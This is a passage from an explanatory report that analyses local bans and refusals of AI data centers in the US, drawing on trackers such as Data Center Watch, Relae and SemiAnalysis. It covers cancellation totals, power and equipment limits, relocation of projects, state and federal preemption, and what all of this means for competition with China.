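Heatmap Pro and GatherGov are commercial services, so a large number is good advertising for them, but they may also search more thoroughly. Either way, the number rose quickly. Early in the year, Heatmap had recorded just over 60 places with a moratorium or restrictive ordinance, according to its *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash*.

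Most of these measures are temporary. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center bans are rapidly multiplying across the US* reported that a tracker run by the hedge fund Interconnected Capital listed 50 active bans in the spring and only four permanent ones. The dataset *Moratorium Nation* shows that a typical moratorium lasts 6 to 12 months. The country also has nearly 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships, so even 632 is less than 2 percent of them.

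### Stopped and delayed projects

The most widely quoted totals come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs. 10a Labs sells its detailed findings on political risk, so it has some interest in making the opposition look serious. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) combines projects that developers have lost with projects that are only delayed. A $5 billion campus delayed by six months therefore adds as much to the total as one that is never built.

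Data Center Watch's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, separated blocked projects from delayed ones and covered about two years up to March 2025. Blocked projects made up $18 billion of the total, or 28 percent. The share may have been similar in the first quarter of 2026, for which Fortune (2026) reported more than 20 cancellations and Data Center Watch counted 75 projects as blocked or delayed.

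In a newer tally limited to cancellations, Relae, which tracks data center projects, counted 16 in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). Local governments formally denied seven of the projects, zoning bans stopped four, and developers withdrew the other five.

The table adds Data Center Watch's second-quarter figures, from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026), and Heatmap Pro's data on 2025 cancellations, from Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026).

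| Period | Compiler | What it counts | Projects | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Data Center Watch, from Fortune | Blocked or stalled | 48 | $156 billion |
| 2025 | Heatmap Pro, from Gizmodo | Canceled | 25 | 4.7 gigawatts |
| January–March 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| April–June 2026 | Data Center Watch, from TechSpot | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
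| July–September 2026 | Relae, from McLaren | Canceled | 16 | $64 billion |

The dollar values depend heavily on a few huge proposals. Relae's cancellations average $4 billion each, while Data Center Watch's second-quarter projects average $1.5 billion. Some sources also present old totals as new. In September 2026, *Data Center Legislation* (2026), a guide from the law firm McGuireWoods, linked that year's local bans to $64 billion in blocked or delayed projects, which appears to be the total from Data Center Watch's first report.

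### Compared with everything being built

*Data center demand exceeds expectations* (Steele, 2026), a report for the property company JLL, put North American data center capacity under construction in mid-2026 at 66 gigawatts. Tenants or owners had already committed to 95 percent of it. The 4.7 gigawatts that developers canceled in 2025 equal about 7 percent of the 66 gigawatts. JLL's rival CBRE (2026) reported only 7.5 gigawatts under construction, but it covers just eight established markets. Both companies earn money from data center deals, but they also told clients about obstacles, and JLL called community acceptance the industry's defining challenge.

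The five biggest builders of hyperscale data centers were also set to raise their capital investments by 67 percent in 2026, to more than $750 billion, according to Axios' *The data center era that's reshaping America* (2026).

Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan* puts the value of planned projects due to start construction between 2026 and 2030 at about $3 trillion. Relae's $64 billion is about 2 percent of that, but it covers only a single quarter. If cancellations continued at that pace for all five years, they would reach $1.28 trillion, or 43 percent. Developers would propose replacements in the meantime, so the net loss would be smaller, perhaps much smaller. Data Center Watch's second-quarter figures also suggest that new proposals are faring worse than the build-out as a whole. It counted 45 disrupted projects, more than half the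 number of large projects it began tracking that quarter.

The strongest case that refusals have hardly mattered comes from SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data center forecasts to investors and technology companies. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) checked local filings against satellite images. Their forecast of what the largest cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1 percent in the six months before June, and their forecast for rented data centers changed by less than 5 percent. They concluded that opponents mostly stop speculative projects that have no equipment on order and no agreement to connect to the grid.

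This is good evidence about 2026, but the firm's method is of little use for later years. Knuhtsen and colleagues dismissed Maine's vetoed moratorium because the state had less than 5 megawatts planned. Yet Governor Mills vetoed the bill to protect a larger project in Jay, which the firm had evidently left out as too uncertain. A forecast that excludes early projects doesn't change when they are cancelled, even though some of them would have been built if nobody had objected. A data center can take more than four years from land purchase to delivery, so many of those losses would show up between 2028 and 2030.

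### Power, equipment and money

In February 2026, the research firm Sightline Climate estimated that 30 to 50 percent of the data centers due to open that year would be late or might never open (Hiar, 2026, *Data center construction delays grow*). The firm blamed a lack of power and grid equipment as well as opposition. Knuhtsen and colleagues think the estimate is far too high. Sightline found about 5 gigawatts under construction nationwide for 2026, while SemiAnalysis found more than that at just two companies.

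Even if SemiAnalysis is right about the total, power seriously limits the build-out. Knuhtsen and colleagues report waits of 7 to 10 years for a grid connection in several metropolitan areas. Major manufacturers have sold their main lines of electrical equipment three to four years ahead, and one part inside large transformers takes three to five years to arrive. CBRE attributed a dip in construction in late 2025 to power-related delays.

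Money has been easier to find. Companies issued $250 billion in AI-related bonds in the first half of 2026, according to JLL, and Nvidia arranged partnerships to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors, according to Data Center World's *Data Center Digest*. Chips can also cause delays. At a campus in Denton, Texas, changes to an Nvidia system forced the operator to redesign equipment. But only about 1 percent of North American data center space is vacant, which suggests that powered buildings are scarcer than chips to fill them. This is weak evidence, because a leased hall waiting for chips wouldn't count as vacant.

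When power is the main limit, refusing a site may not reduce the national total. If a region has enough power for ten new campuses and developers propose twenty, towns can refuse five and the remaining fifteen are still enough to use all the power. A refusal sets a developer back more when the site already has a grid connection, because the developer usually can't move the connection to another site.

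Opposition can also make a power problem worse. Project Jupiter, the Oracle and OpenAI complex in New Mexico, planned to use two gas plants instead of the grid. It requested a limit for each plant of just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the level at which stricter air rules apply. State regulators calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. After receiving about 7,155 comments, they ordered a hearing and postponed their decision. Oracle withdrew the turbines in April 2026 and proposed fuel cells, which emit much less but still need gas. The state had already refused to let the gas pipeline cross state land, and in May the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission began a full review of the route.

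Oracle had told investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis now expects it in 2029. No town refused the project, but Knuhtsen and colleagues say organized opponents slowed it at each step. They consider it a rare case of opposition delaying a well-funded project. A few more delays like this would slow the national build-out more than many moratoriums in places where nobody was about to build.

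### Where refused projects go

Many developers withdraw before a vote so that opponents in other counties can't point to a formal rejection. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that these developers then move to a friendlier place, submit a revised design, or choose old industrial or unincorporated land that needs fewer approvals. Large companies hold land in several places so they have these options. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, warns in *Bans and Moratoriums* that developers may respond to local bans by moving to neighboring districts with weaker rules, and it recommends state action to prevent this.

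The national pattern is consistent with local refusals pushing projects elsewhere. *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas* (Tilton, 2026) reports that most planned data centers are in rural areas, while bans are mostly in metropolitan ones. JLL found that 77 percent of capacity under construction was in "frontier" markets such as West Texas, Ohio and Louisiana. But developers were already going to these markets for power and land, so these figures don't show how many moved because of a refusal. Data Center Frontier's *Reports* concludes that power shortages and opposition have changed where and how companies build more than how much they build.

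Data Center Watch's public summaries don't show whether a blocked project later opened somewhere else, and a relocated project may appear as a cancellation in one county and a new proposal in another. The plan that Convergence described as moving from Georgia to South Carolina would be an example. Relocation could also delay a project by a few months if the company has a second site ready, or by years if it has to start again by buying land.

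Some growth may be moving abroad. North America accounted for 64 percent of the power in new proposals above 100 megawatts in the first half of 2026, down from 80 percent in 2025, according to Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026). The share for Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 14 to 21 percent. If the worldwide total continued at its 2025 rate, the power proposed in North America fell by a fifth. The shift could reflect local opposition, but also power shortages or a few huge announcements elsewhere. Many of these proposals will never be built.

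Refused projects could also move to federal land, since Trump ordered several departments in 2025 to look for sites there. They might avoid a council's rezoning vote, but they would still need power and water.

### Can a state or Congress overrule a town?

Local governments get their zoning power from the state, so a legislature can generally take it back, though some state constitutions limit this. West Virginia took back this power for data centers. In Texas, where counties have little of this power, Hood County's commissioners twice declined to pause applications after hearing doubts about their legal authority, according to Perkins Coie's *The Rack Report* (2026).

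More states could follow West Virginia, but doing so would be politically difficult. Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) argues that state preemption worked for housing but is unlikely to work for data centers because they are so unpopular. The libertarian magazine published this two months before the election, and the results gave legislators even less reason to force data centers on towns. States can also use the same power to block data centers in towns that want them. A Georgia bill would have barred every city and county from issuing permits for them until March 2027.

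Congress could probably override local zoning under its power to regulate interstate commerce. It already limits towns' power to refuse cell phone towers, and it lets federally approved gas pipelines cross land whose owners object. But neither the SPEED Act nor the failed Protect American AI Act would override a council's refusal to rezone, and an executive order can't do so by itself. With Democrats about to control both chambers and Hawley calling for a moratorium, Congress is unlikely to pass a law overriding local zoning soon.

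Developers can challenge local refusals in court, and TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* reports that some have already won. The threat of damages alone can make a small county back down, as the $100 million suit against Hill County showed.

### Would refusals cost the country its lead over China?

Trump's claim that local opposition helps China is true only if refusals reduce total US construction by enough to matter. In September 2025, companies worldwide had more than 23 gigawatts of data center capacity under construction, about three quarters of it in the United States, according to the BloombergNEF analyst Arnold (2026). That is about 17 gigawatts in the United States and 6 in all other countries combined, including China. Refusals would have had to stop about two thirds of US construction to bring it down to 6 gigawatts. The estimate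 is a year old and may miss some Chinese projects, but the margin is large.

A shortfall in capacity also amounts to a delay. If American capacity grew by 67 percent a year, the same rate as the big companies' spending, being 10 percent short would put the country about two and a half months behind schedule. Losing 7 percent, the ratio of 2025's cancellations to current construction, would cause a delay of less than two months, even if no canceled project moved elsewhere. In an extreme case, if developers lost 43 percent of planned projects and replaced none, the delay would be about 13 months, or about two years if capacity grew by only 30 percent a year.

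A two-month delay would matter only if the United States and China were almost level. A delay of one or two years could matter a great deal, but it would happen only if cancellations continued for years and developers found almost no other sites. A Chinese company would also need enough chips to use an American delay to catch up. The administration's argument is therefore weak as a criticism of any one town, but it would become more serious if many states imposed long halts. Abbott's short freeze in Texas paused nearly 50 gigawatts of requests for grid connections, according to Data Center World. That is about ten times the capacity canceled nationwide in 2025, though many of the requests were probably speculative.

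Americans seem to see little conflict between leading in AI and refusing data centers locally. JLL cites figures that 79 percent support US leadership in AI, while only 14 percent support a data center in their community.

### Opponents who want slower building

Some opponents would welcome a national slowdown. Local Progress' *No Buildout For Billionaires* (2026), a guide for local officials, describes how to stop, slow and restrict data centers and says that the build-out "is not inevitable." It argues that companies depend on getting approvals before communities can assess the risks, so stricter reviews would change their plans. Sanders's bill goes further and treats slower AI development as a benefit in itself. A warning that refusals delay advanced AI will not persuade people who think it is dangerous, unless they also think China would go ahead and build something worse.

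Slower building could also appeal to people who want data centers eventually, because it would give new power plants time to open. Refusals would provide that time only if they lowered a region's total demand instead of moving it from, say, Virginia to Ohio.
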